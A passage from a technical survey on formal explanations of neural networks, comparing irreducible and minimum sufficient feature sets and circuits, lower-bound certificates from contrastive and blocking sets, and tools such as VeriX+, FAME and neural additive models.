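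VeriX+ is clearly the better tool, but its success counts against the view that an irreducible answer is close enough. VeriX's irreducible explanations for traffic signs were on average at least 60% larger than necessary, even though VeriX used an order designed to approximate the minimum. Before VeriX+ appeared, a user could reasonably have assumed that these explanations were nearly as small as possible. The gap can be larger still with a plain sequential order. In another of the comparisons, the same deletion procedure returned 158 pixels for handwritten digits in sequential order and 82 in the VeriX+ order, so the sequential explanations were at least 92% larger than necessary.

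Nobody knows how far the VeriX+ explanations are from the minimum. Wu and colleagues say the explanations are only locally optimal, and that finding the global optimum often takes too much computation to be useful because it means searching an exponential number of local optima. Other recent tools use the same standard. *FAME* (2026) uses a different method to discard pixels, then runs VeriX+ at the end to ensure the result is irreducible. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) compares several orders and finds that the best one depends on the dataset and the network.

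### Why a good order guarantees nothing

When the test is monotone, some order of deletions always ends at a minimum set. It deletes everything outside that set first. Every deletion passes, because what remains still contains the minimum set, and after that nothing more can be removed. But finding such an order is as hard as finding the minimum. Now that OpenAI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, Khot and Regev's result on vertex cover implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time rule for choosing the order can always get within, say, 1.9 times the minimum, even for models on which each check is easy.

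The rules that VeriX and VeriX+ use have a more specific weakness, which is that they score each feature while all the others stay at their current values. Suppose that a model has n features between 0 and 1 and gives the score

s = max(0.9·x1, min(x2, x3, ..., xn)),

and that it predicts "yes" when s is above 0.5. When every feature equals 1, the score is 1. Setting x1 to 0 leaves the score at 1, while setting any other single feature to 0 lowers it to 0.9. Feature x1 therefore looks the least important, and both tools would delete it first if they allowed features to vary over their full range. As in the OR model, this leaves an explanation of n−1 features, although x1 alone is sufficient. A random order goes wrong only if x1 happens to come first, so here the careful order always gives the worst irreducible answer and a random one nearly always gives the best.

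This model is artificial, and on real images the careful orders clearly help. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX's order with 100 random orders on each of ten images, and VeriX's order almost always gave the smaller explanation. That is good evidence that it beats deleting in random order, but the comparison doesn't measure how far its explanations are from the minimum size.

### Cost and guarantee at larger scales

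The guarantee of irreducibility also depends on the verifier settling every check. Some faster verifiers never wrongly approve a deletion but sometimes return "unknown", and the tool then has to keep the feature. With one of these, VeriX's explanations for handwritten digits grew from 181 pixels to 331 and were no longer irreducible. For larger networks, such a verifier may be the only practical option. VeriX+ does not yet scale to large language models, so an overseer of one can't currently get an irreducible answer.

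For some simple models, on the other hand, finding the smallest explanation takes no longer than finding an irreducible one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) studies linear classifiers that decline to decide when their score falls between two thresholds. An explanation of a refusal fixes enough features to keep the score between the thresholds. The optimization problem used to find the fewest such features is NP-hard in general, but a standard solver took 0.17 seconds on average for images with 784 pixels, while an existing method for finding irreducible explanations took 65 seconds. The older method is slower partly because it calls a solver once per pixel, although simple arithmetic is enough to check a set of features in a linear model. A better implementation would probably remove most of the difference, but there would still be little reason to settle for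 an irreducible explanation when the smallest one can be found in a fifth of a second.

### What "minimal" means in circuit research

Circuit researchers rarely have a verifier, so they have developed looser ways to check that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Wang and colleagues did this for the IOI circuit with the minimality criterion that Niels and Iván later criticised. Let F(C) be the average difference between the scores that circuit C gives to the right and wrong names. Each head v then needs some set K of other heads that makes the following difference large:

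|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

For each of the 26 heads in the circuit, Wang and colleagues found a set K of other heads in the circuit such that, with K already removed, removing the head as well changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's 3.56.

The criterion shows that each head does something in at least one damaged version of the circuit, which is much weaker than showing that the intact circuit needs it. For example, one of the backup heads acts mainly when other heads are missing. It meets the criterion because removing it lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.41 once the other name-moving heads and the negative heads have been removed.

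Wang and colleagues chose this criterion so that if a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough, the explanation includes both, since the model uses both. Under their criterion, the circuit with both copies counts as minimal because each part matters once the other copy is removed. This aim is sensible, but it is almost the opposite of looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour.

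Their baseline circuit shows the difference. It keeps 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and three others. Its score is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit is off by 0.46. So if the test is matching the full model's average score, removing half of the "minimal" circuit improves the result. The reason to prefer the larger circuit is that it matches the model better when groups of heads are removed at random or by type. When a search picked the most damaging removals, both circuits did about equally badly.

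In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) directly test whether circuits contain unnecessary connections. They remove one connection and measure how much the circuit's performance changes. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times with different paths. A connection counts as unnecessary if there is strong statistical evidence that removing it changes performance no more than most of these random removals do. A circuit passes if the test finds no such connection.

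They applied the test to six circuits. The two that were built into models by hand passed, as did two from very small transformers, one that continues repeated text and one that completes the documentation of Python functions. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect. So could about 50% of the connections in the other circuit, which makes the model give an event such as a war an end year later than its start year. That circuit was therefore at least twice as large as necessary, a bigger gap than any of the averages that Ignatiev and colleagues measured.

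Passing the test also doesn't establish that a circuit is "as small as possible", which is how Shi and colleagues describe the ideal of minimality. They test connections one at a time, which at best establishes local minimality, and a circuit passes by default when the evidence against its connections is too weak. They report that the Python circuit passed even though they could remove a small group of its connections without harm.

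*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores circuit-finding methods rather than individual circuits. Each method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour each circuit recovers and plots this against size. One of its two scores is the area between this curve and perfect recovery, so 0 is best. A method does well if even its small circuits are faithful. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75 and the best method scores 0.02.

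*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on this benchmark, describes the task as finding "a minimal set of model components". The successful entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable. But a good score doesn't show that a circuit is minimal in any of the senses defined earlier. Mueller and colleagues say their measure is mainly useful for comparing methods.

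The benchmark's score is not very sensitive to small circuits either, because it measures size on a linear scale. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the horizontal axis. Suppose one method recovers the full behaviour with 0.1% of the connections, while another recovers none of it below 1% and all of it from 1% up. The second method's smallest faithful circuit is ten times larger, but its score is worse by less than 0.01.

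## The view that every finding should carry a bound on how far it is from the smallest

Suppose a tool returns an irreducible explanation with seven features, and a proof shows that every explanation needs at least five. The explanation is then at most 7/5, or 1.4, times the size of the smallest one. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal Approximated Minimal Explanations of Neural Networks*, use these numbers to illustrate the ratio that their tool computes for every explanation. The explanation gives an upper bound on the size of the minimum, and the proof gives a lower bound. The tool can therefore limit how far its explanation is from the minimum without finding the minimum, by ruling out much smaller explanations.

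Showing that an explanation is at most a certain amount larger than the smallest one requires a lower bound on the smallest one's size. Comparing deletion orders cannot provide that bound. VeriX+ found smaller explanations than VeriX, which showed that the VeriX explanations were too large by at least the difference, but not how much smaller an explanation could be.

### Lower bounds from contrastive sets

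The sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, so the smallest hitting set of all contrastive sets is the minimum explanation.

Listing every contrastive set is rarely possible, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation. The minimum explanation hits every set on the partial list, so it must be at least as large as the smallest hitting set for that list. Adding more contrastive sets can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged.

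Conversely, the irreducible contrastive sets are the irreducible hitting sets of the sufficient sets. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for machine-learning models. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the idea to Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis.

A small version of the earlier OR model shows how the bound works:

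f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), at the input (1, 1, 1)

To change the output to 0, x1 must become 0, and so must x2 or x3. The irreducible contrastive sets are therefore {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Feature x1 hits both, so the lower bound is 1. If greedy deletion tries removing x1 first, it returns the irreducible set {x2, x3}, which has two features, so the certified ratio is 2. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) has an example with the same structure, a list of three rules whose irreducible explanations are {1, 2} and {3} and whose contrastive sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

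In the version with 100 features, greedy deletion can return 99 of them. Every contrastive set contains x1, so the lower bound is still 1 and the certified ratio is 99. An overseer who saw that ratio would know not to treat the 99 features as the shortest account of the prediction. The smallest hitting set, x1 alone, is also a candidate for a better answer, and one more test shows that it is sufficient.

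### Bounds that need no solver

A single input proves that a set is contrastive if it differs from x only on that set and gets a different prediction. Anyone can check this by running the model once. But finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general and, as the vertex cover results showed, hard even to approximate well. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimization solvers can still find it in practice, and that this route is often faster than searching for a minimum explanation directly.

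If the contrastive sets don't overlap, counting them gives a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set, because a sufficient set needs a different feature from each. For the model (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) AND (x5 OR x6) at the all-ones input, the three pairs in brackets are contrastive and disjoint, so every explanation has at least three features. Greedy deletion returns three, so its answer must be a minimum.

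Counting disjoint sets can also give a bound below the true minimum. Suppose f is 1 when at least two of three features are 1. At the all-ones input, every pair of features is contrastive, but any two pairs overlap, so the bound is only 1. The true minimum is 2, the size of the smallest hitting set for the three pairs.

A feature belongs to every sufficient set exactly when it forms a contrastive set by itself, meaning that changing it alone can alter the prediction. If changing feature i alone can alter the prediction, every sufficient set must include i. If it can't, all the other features together form a sufficient set without i.

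A verifier can find every indispensable feature of a model with n features in n checks, one per feature. These are usually the easiest checks, because only one feature varies in each. If the indispensable features are sufficient by themselves, they are the minimum explanation and the only irreducible one. In the OR model, by contrast, no feature is indispensable. Neither feature can be removed from the explanation {x2, x3}, but another explanation contains neither of them.

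### Raising the lower bound until it meets the answer

The method that Ignatiev and colleagues used to find minimum explanations works by raising a lower bound, since each set it proposes is a smallest hitting set for the contrastive sets found so far. On the three-feature OR model, it could run like this:

| Round | Proposed set | Input that refutes it | New contrastive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no features | (0, 0, 0) | {x1, x2, x3} |
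| 2 | {x2} | (0, 1, 0) | {x1, x3} |
| 3 | {x3} | (0, 0, 1) | {x1, x2} |
| 4 | {x1} | none | |

The proposal in round 4 passes, so it is a minimum. In the worst case the method needs exponentially many solver calls, but the size of each proposal is a lower bound on the minimum size. Someone who runs out of time can therefore compare the size of the latest proposal with that of an explanation from greedy deletion.

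The choice of counterexample affects how fast the bound rises. The input in round 1 changed all three features, so its contrastive set contains all of them and any nonempty proposal hits it. Smaller contrastive sets restrict the proposals more, so it can be worth restoring as many of the changed features as possible before adding a set to the list.

### Two searches at once

Bassan and Katz run a search for each bound in parallel. Greedy deletion supplies the upper bound. It tries to delete the least important features first, using importance scores from LIME, a popular heuristic explanation tool. Meanwhile, a second search checks every feature alone, and then every pair of features that are not individually indispensable. The lower bound is

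(number of indispensable features) + (size of the smallest vertex cover of the contrastive pairs).

Adding the two numbers is valid because the pairs contain no indispensable features, so no feature counts twice. The paper's appendix extends the formula by also adding the sizes of separate hitting sets for triples and larger sets, but that does not work in general. For (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3 OR x4) at the all-ones input, the contrastive sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}, plus any sets that contain them. Adding one feature for the pair and one for the triple gives 2, although x1 alone is sufficient. A correct bound requires a single hitting set for the pairs and triples together. The experiments used only single features and pairs, so this error doesn't affect them.

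The two searches also share information. Deletion can skip the indispensable features, and once it has deleted one feature of a contrastive pair, it has to keep the other. When a deletion fails because the verifier finds an input with a different prediction, the tool holds the already deleted features at that input's values and looks for other features that can now change the prediction on their own. Those features also have to stay in the explanation, so deletion can skip them too.

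Bassan and Katz tested the method on two small networks, each with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, and 10 outputs. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For each dataset, they took the 100 images on which the network was least confident and allowed one hour per image on a single processor core.

| | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
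|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 96.6% | 87.6% |
| Runs that finished within the hour | 16% | 100% |
| Average running time in seconds | 3,265 | 141 |
| Average certified ratio | 1.61 | 1.19 |

(The paper's appendix gives 1.23 rather than 1.19 for clothing.)

These ratios are much more informative than a list of several hundred pixels alone, because they limit how much of an explanation could be unnecessary even though nobody found a minimum. The true gap may be smaller than the certified ratio, since the lower bound may be below the true minimum. For the digits, most runs ended before every pixel had been tested for deletion, so further deletions might have improved the ratio.

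However, the reported ratios may be too favourable. Bassan and Katz computed the vertex cover with the simple factor-2 method described earlier, so only half of the result can safely count towards a lower bound. The paper doesn't mention halving it. If they used the full cover, the ratios they could certify might be up to twice as large as those in the table.

### Robust predictions are harder to bound

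The choice of images probably helped as well. Bassan and Katz chose low-confidence predictions because explanations are most useful when the decision is unclear, and because the explanations tend to be larger. But low-confidence predictions are also easy to change, so these images are likely to have many small contrastive sets, whereas an image with a robust prediction may have none.

Suppose f is 1 when at least 50 of 100 features are 1. At the all-ones input, any 50 features are sufficient and no 49 are, so greedy deletion returns a minimum explanation regardless of the order in which it tries features. But every contrastive set contains at least 51 features, so a search limited to single features and pairs finds none and gives a lower bound of 0.

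Allowing larger contrastive sets doesn't help much. To certify a ratio of 2, the tool needs a lower bound of 25, so its list of contrastive sets must rule out every set of 24 features. A contrastive set of 51 features rules out only the sets of 24 drawn from the other 49. That is about 6 × 10^13 of the roughly 8 × 10^22 sets of 24, so the list needs more than a billion contrastive sets. Someone who knows the formula for f can prove the exact bound of 50 in one line.

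A poor ratio can therefore mean either that the explanation is too long or that the model resists small changes. This limits the method's value for safety work, because developers often train models to resist such changes.

### Larger units

Grouping features makes the search easier. Bassan and Katz also divided each image into patches of related pixels and required an explanation to include or exclude whole patches. Every run then finished within the hour, in about two minutes on average. For the digits, the explanations were at most 1.49 times as large as the smallest explanation made of whole patches. Compared with the smallest explanation made of individual pixels, the certified ratio was 5.13. The corresponding figures for clothing were 1.15 and 1.62. (The question about halving the vertex cover applies to these numbers too.)

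Patches may well be easier for people to understand, and the bound of 1.49 is useful to someone who wants an explanation in patches. But a reader who sees only that number could mistake a very loose explanation for a tight one, so a report should always name the unit.

### Blocking sets for circuits

Hadad and colleagues apply the same idea to circuits. They replace the contrastive set with a *blocking set*, a group of network components that cannot all be left out of a circuit if it is to pass the faithfulness test. Every passing circuit therefore contains at least one component from each blocking set, so the size of a smallest hitting set for some of the blocking sets is a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit.

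Checking the definition directly would mean testing every circuit that leaves the group out. If the test is monotone, it is enough to test the full network with the group removed. This is the largest circuit without the group, so if it fails, every smaller circuit without the group fails too. Monotonicity also ensures that the smallest hitting set of all blocking sets is a minimum circuit. If a circuit that hit every blocking set failed the test, the components outside it would form a blocking set that it missed.

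If the test isn't monotone, this shortcut can produce a false certificate. In the XOR network from the first section, removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network changes its output. The shortcut therefore treats each of the five as a blocking set and gives a lower bound of 5. Greedy deletion returns those same five components, so the certified ratio is 1, which should mean that no smaller circuit passes, but v1 alone does. Reporting this bound with the circuit would be more misleading than reporting only the circuit.

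Hadad and colleagues therefore applied the stricter test they designed to be monotone to a handwritten-digit network with 34 neurons, one image at a time. A circuit passes if its score for the correct digit stays within 2.0 of the full network's score on every image that differs from the original by at most 0.01 in each pixel. During this check, the neurons outside the circuit may take any values that the network gives them on images within 0.012 of the original. These regions meet one condition of the monotonicity theorem, but Hadad and colleagues don't report checking whether the trained network meets the other, which concerns combinations of neuron values from different inputs.

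The search tests groups of one, two and then three neurons, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of these sizes, before any are skipped. After each size, a solver finds a smallest hitting set. If that set passes the faithfulness test, it is a certified minimum circuit. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

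They ran this on 50 images. No circuit from greedy deletion was smaller than its lower bound, which is consistent with the test being monotone but doesn't prove it. In some runs the greedy circuit met the bound exactly, and in some the hitting set itself passed the test. They plot the results but give no count of either outcome and no average ratio. The experiment suggests that the method can sometimes certify a minimum circuit in a very small network, but we can't tell how often. (They excluded one run in which the circuit with no neurons at all passed the test.)

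Methods with stronger guarantees also took longer to run. The binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit was the fastest but produced the largest circuits. Greedy deletion was slower and produced smaller ones, and the search for blocking sets was the slowest.

### Undecided checks

When a verifier runs out of time, greedy deletion can safely keep the component being tested, as VeriX does with pixels. But a tool computing a lower bound must not count an undecided group as a blocking set, because the bound may then be higher than the true minimum.

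Hadad and colleagues' algorithm adds a group whenever the test does not hold. They limited each check to 30 seconds but do not say how they treated groups that reached the limit. In their other experiments, they recorded such checks as unknown and left them out of the robustness figures. If they counted any timed-out groups as blocking sets here, the affected lower bounds would be invalid, and a greedy circuit that met such a bound might not be a minimum.

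Checks that are stricter than the definition of sufficiency cause a similar problem. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses one for additive models, which sum the outputs of several smaller networks. The check varies each network's inputs separately, even when networks share a feature. A set that passes is certainly sufficient, but a set might fail only because the check gave one feature two values at once. To prove that a set is contrastive, the tool has to find a real input that changes the prediction.

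### A smaller circuit from a weaker test

The size of a circuit also depends on how strict its faithfulness test is. Hadad and colleagues ran greedy deletion with two tests, both of which set the components outside the circuit to zero and require the circuit's score for the correct class to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's score. (For an aircraft taxiing task, they compare the network's single output instead.) The sampled test checks this on three inputs, while the certified test uses a verifier to check it on every input in a small region around those three. The researchers then used the verifier to check whether the circuits found with the sampled test were also faithful throughout the region.

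| Task (components) | Sampled: size | Sampled: faithful throughout the region | Sampled: seconds | Certified: size | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (34 neurons) | 12.56 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.84 | 612 |
| Everyday objects (72 filters) | 16.47 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.18 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs (48 filters) | 28.91 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.59 | 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (8 filters) | 5.77 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.82 | 180 |

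All the certified circuits are faithful throughout the region. For the digits, the sampled circuits are 21% smaller and took about 2,000 times less computing time to find, but four in five of them fail to match the network somewhere in the region. A comparison of size alone would favor the sampled circuits, but they are smaller mainly because they had to meet a weaker requirement.

Every circuit that passes the certified test also passes the sampled one, so the smallest circuit under the sampled test can't be larger than the smallest under the certified test. A lower bound for the sampled test therefore also holds for the certified test, but a lower bound for the certified test may be too high for the sampled one. This experiment has no lower bound for either test, because Hadad and colleagues don't show that tests are monotone when components outside the circuit are set to zero.

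Changing the region or the tolerance also changes the size of the circuit. Allowing each pixel of the digits to vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01 increased the certified circuits from about 16 neurons to 29, most of the network. Keeping the region the same and raising the tolerance from 2 to 3 reduced them to 12.27 neurons, slightly fewer than the sampled circuits had at a tolerance of 2.

An individual circuit's size does not reliably indicate how faithful it is. On one set of roundabout-sign images, the sampled test produced a 35-filter circuit that failed within the region, while the certified test produced a 26-filter circuit that did not fail there.

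Another experiment held the circuit's input fixed and varied the values of the components outside the circuit. For the digits, setting those components to zero gave circuits of 20.0 neurons on average, and setting them to their mean values gave 19.2. Only 58% and 56% of these circuits, respectively, stayed faithful when the outside components took the values the network produces on nearby images. Greedy deletion with a verifier that checked all those values gave circuits of 17.0 neurons on average, and all of them stayed faithful.

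Here the certified circuits are smaller, probably because values from nearby images are close to the originals, while zero can be far from anything the network normally produces. With a larger region, the certified circuits grew to 23.2 neurons. Neither test is always stricter than the other, so a lower bound for one wouldn't apply to the other. The faithfulness percentages also exclude undecided checks, which were 12% of all checks for the digits in this experiment and 31% for everyday objects.

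### Larger networks

Recent work has done more to speed up deletion than to improve lower bounds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) treats the many checks behind one explanation as related problems that differ only in which features they hold fixed, so a verifier can reuse what it learned from earlier checks. The same approach could plausibly speed up a search for contrastive sets. The paper describes the goal as finding "a smallest subset" of features, but its definition of minimality requires only an irreducible one.

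*FAME* produces explanations for a residual network that classifies photographs, and it includes a measure called the worst-case distance to minimality. Unlike the bound that Bassan and Katz propose, it measures the distance to an irreducible explanation rather than a minimum one. The distance averaged 44 pixels on one handwritten-digit network and 104 on another. Running VeriX+ afterwards reduced the average explanation by less than one pixel on the first network and about nine on the second. Even a distance of zero would not rule out a much smaller explanation made of different pixels.

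Counterexamples can be hard to find in large networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* tests a digit-recognition network with about 230,000 activation units, trained to resist small changes. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, standard deletion took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples, so it produced no contrastive sets for building a lower bound.

The paper's alternative method lets undecided pixels vary in later checks instead of fixing them. It took about 74 minutes per image and found counterexamples for 207 pixels on average. This does not show that every explanation needs at least 207 pixels, because each counterexample may change one of the 207 together with any pixels the tool has already allowed to vary. One of those freed pixels could belong to every resulting contrastive set, as x1 does in the OR model. To get a useful lower bound, the tool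 would have to look for counterexamples that overlap less.

For input features, lower bounds may still be possible on networks too large for any verifier. Proving that a set of features is contrastive takes only one input with a different prediction, and researchers routinely find such inputs with adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that make a model's prediction wrong. Twenty disjoint contrastive sets would prove that every explanation needs at least 20 features, even if nobody could prove that any short list was sufficient.

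Circuits in large models are a harder case. GPT-2 small has 497,784 groups of up to three attention heads, and it would be feasible to run the model without each group on a sample of sentences. But if removing a group breaks the behaviour, this shows that the group is a blocking set only if the test is monotone. The usual tests may well not be monotone for this model, since some of its heads make the correct answer less likely.

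## The view that models and questions should be chosen so that the minimum can be found

The hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every prediction of every network. They leave open whether the problem is easier for particular kinds of network, and whether an overseer could learn what they need from an easier question. Some researchers therefore change the model or the question so that the smallest answer can be found in practice.

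### One set for every input

Simas asks which features the model needs across all inputs, rather than which features fix one prediction. A set of features is *globally sufficient* if any two inputs that agree on it get the same prediction. When every combination of feature values can occur, there is only one irreducible globally sufficient set, and it is also the smallest. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) had already proved this for yes-or-no features in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, and shown that greedy deletion finds the set regardless of the order in which it considers features.

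Simas's proof covers features with any finite number of values and splices two inputs together. Suppose that I and J are both globally sufficient, and that s and s′ are any two inputs that agree on the features that I and J share. A third input t copies s on the features in I and s′ everywhere else.

- t agrees with s on all of I, so t and s get the same prediction.
- t also agrees with s′ on all of J. It copies the part of J outside I from s′, and on the part inside I, s and s′ agree anyway. So t and s′ get the same prediction.

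Therefore s and s′ get the same prediction, so the shared features are globally sufficient by themselves. Two different irreducible sets can't exist, because the features they shared would form a smaller sufficient set inside each.

The second step fails for a single prediction. In the OR model at the all-ones input, {x1} and {x2, ..., xn} are both sufficient but have no features in common. The second set guarantees an output of 1 only for inputs where x2 to xn are all 1. It guarantees nothing about two inputs that agree on x2 to xn but have a 0 among those features.

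The unique global set contains exactly the features that can change some prediction when changed alone. A verifier can therefore check each feature once, looking for two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different predictions. Each check is still coNP-complete for a neural network, but the verifier doesn't have to search through combinations of features. Bassan and colleagues show that this lowers the complexity of finding the minimum from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete for multilayer networks, and from NP-complete to polynomial time for decision trees.

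Perceptrons are the opposite case. Simple arithmetic gives each feature's contribution at a single input, but it can be hard to find out whether a feature matters at any input. Suppose the features are 0 or 1, the weights are positive whole numbers, and the model answers yes when the weighted total reaches T. A feature with weight 1 matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T − 1. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

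The global question suits an overseer who wants to check that a lending model ignores gender, since a feature outside the global set never affects a prediction. It is much less useful to an applicant who wants to know why the model refused them. In the OR model, the global set contains all n features, because x1 matters whenever x2 is 0, and each of the others matters when x1 is 0 and the rest are 1. Using the global set therefore removes the size gap but loses the one-feature explanation of the all-ones prediction.

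Asking about all inputs doesn't always make the smallest or best answer easier to find. *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, by Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, studies conditions that guarantee a given outcome. For example, a bank's model might approve every applicant who has stable employment and either has debt and good credit or has no debt and poor credit. Many such conditions can hold for one model. For multilayer networks, deciding whether a given condition is as general as possible is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose complements are in Σ₂ᵖ.

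### Combinations that never occur

The splicing proof also needs t to be a possible input. Simas gives a minimal example where it isn't. A model has two features and only receives (0, 0) and (1, 1), which get different predictions. Either feature tells the two inputs apart, so {x1} and {x2} are both irreducible. Splicing the inputs would give (0, 1), which never occurs.

Those two sets are the same size, but with more features the sizes can differ. Suppose a loan application lists the income from ten sources and their total, and the model approves anyone whose total is above a threshold. The total alone is sufficient. On correctly completed forms, the ten amounts together are sufficient too, and dropping any of them would leave the total unknown. If greedy deletion drops the total first, it returns ten features instead of one. If forms with a wrong total could also occur, the ten amounts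 would no longer be sufficient, and the total would be the only irreducible set.

In general, when a logical circuit describes which inputs can occur, Simas proves that finding the smallest global set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete again.

Simas also used a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits to measure the effect of the choice of inputs. The tree takes each image as sixteen blocks of pixels, each at one of four brightness levels. It labels 76.7% of held-out images correctly, but the audit only concerns which blocks determine the tree's predictions, whether or not they are correct.

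The held-out images gave 510 distinct inputs. Simas searched all 65,536 sets of blocks and found that the smallest sufficient sets for these inputs had eleven blocks. Five of the nine irreducible sets were this size, so someone who stopped at the first irreducible set could have found one of the four larger ones.

If the tree may receive any of the 4^16 possible inputs (about 4.3 billion), the only irreducible set has fifteen blocks. Four of those blocks are missing from the eleven-block set Simas selected. For each of the four, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

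The tree's structure made it possible to compare 7,260 pairs of leaves instead of running all 4.3 billion inputs. Each of the 121 leaves gives one prediction for a box of inputs, defined by a range of levels for each block. A block matters if two leaves with different predictions have overlapping ranges on all the other blocks, because one can then pick an input from each leaf so that the two differ only in that block. A neural network has no comparably short list of boxes, so checking one requires a verifier.

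Neither number is right for every purpose. The tree may need fewer than fifteen blocks in practice, because some of the 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like handwriting. Eleven blocks are enough for the 510 inputs in the test, but may not be enough for other images.

### Allowing exceptions on average

A global set that must work without exception may contain nearly every feature, so in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues also analyze a looser test. The test draws an input at random, keeps its values on the chosen set, and redraws the other features. The set passes if the probability that the prediction stays the same, averaged over inputs, meets a chosen threshold.

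In the earlier model, which refuses loans only to applicants with debts and no guarantor, fixing an approved applicant's debts made approval less likely. But averaged over all applicants, the probability of an unchanged prediction rises from 62.5% with nothing fixed to 75% with the debts fixed and 100% with both features fixed. Fixing another feature can never lower this average, so the test is monotone and greedy deletion always ends at an irreducible set.

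That set may not be the smallest, however. Bassan and colleagues prove that when the required probability can be below 100%, there can be more than one irreducible set, and the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

They can still bound the gap if the features are independent of each other. In that case, fixing a feature raises the average at least as much when more of the other features are already fixed, a property called *supermodularity*. In the loan example, fixing the debts adds 12.5 percentage points alone and 25 if the guarantor is already fixed. A method that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the most useful one then comes within a certain factor of the minimum. The factor is larger when features matter much more together than separately. The corresponding test for contrastive sets has the opposite property, *submodularity*, and a better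 guarantee, with a factor on the order of ln N for a dataset of N inputs.

These bounds apply to neural networks when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, but the independence condition is a serious restriction. Features in a dataset can be exactly independent only if every combination of their values appears in it, which almost never happens when there are many features.

Without independence, greedy deletion still finds an irreducible set in polynomial time for any model that is fast to run. But the result can depend more on the dataset than on the model. If every applicant in the data has a different income, income alone passes the test even for a model that ignores income, because fixing an applicant's income leaves only that applicant to draw.

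### Models that add up their features

For single predictions, the minimum becomes reachable if the model has the right form. A *neural additive model* has a separate small neural network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

It answers yes if the score is at least 0. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, give a method for finding a minimum sufficient set. For a "yes" prediction, it works as follows:

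1. For each feature, a verifier estimates how far that feature's network can lower the score when the feature varies. It repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer, and can do this for all the features in parallel.
2. Once the intervals no longer overlap, the method ranks the features by the size of this drop.
3. The method fixes the m features with the largest drops, and a verifier checks whether the full model still always answers yes. A binary search finds the smallest m that works.

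The ranking is reliable because the model is additive. Each small network takes only its own feature as input, so all the free features can have their worst values at once. The lowest possible score is therefore the current score minus the sum of their drops. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first frees as many as possible before that lowest score falls below 0.

The OR model can be written in this form. With ten features, its score is

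9·x1 + x2 + x3 + ... + x10 − 9,

which is at least 0 exactly when x1 is 1 or all the others are. At the all-ones input the score is 9. Freeing x1 can cost nine points, while freeing any other feature costs one. The new method frees the nine cheap features, which brings the lowest score to exactly 0, and keeps x1. Greedy deletion in numerical order spends all nine points on x1 and then has to keep the other nine features.

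Bassan and colleagues compared their method with greedy deletion on three datasets. They ran greedy deletion in a plain order and in an order based on sensitivity, similar to the one VeriX uses. The table gives average sizes in features and average times in seconds.

| Dataset | Minimum: size | Minimum: time | Sensitivity order: size | Sensitivity order: time | Plain order: size | Plain order: time |
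|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.00 | 36 | 16.27 | 637 | 16.58 | 635 |
| Credit | 3.76 | 133 | 3.82 | 408 | 12.42 | 474 |
| Home-equity loans | 5.59 | 318 | 9.45 | 250 | 15.60 | 146 |

These results are also evidence against the view that an irreducible answer is close enough. On the small datasets that Ignatiev and colleagues studied, irreducible explanations were at most 32% larger than the minimum on average. Here, even with the careful order, they were 2% larger for credit, 69% larger for home-equity loans, and about four times as large for breast cancer. (The verifier has time limits and numerical tolerances, so greedy deletion may have kept a few features that it could have removed.)

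Finding the minimum was much faster than greedy deletion on two of the datasets. On the home-equity loan dataset, it was slower than both versions of greedy deletion, so getting the stronger guarantee sometimes takes longer.

The verifier was necessary for these guarantees. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the method took only five to seven seconds on the credit and home-equity data, and the sets shrank to about three features. But only 31% of the sets for the credit data and 25% of those for the home-equity data were sufficient.

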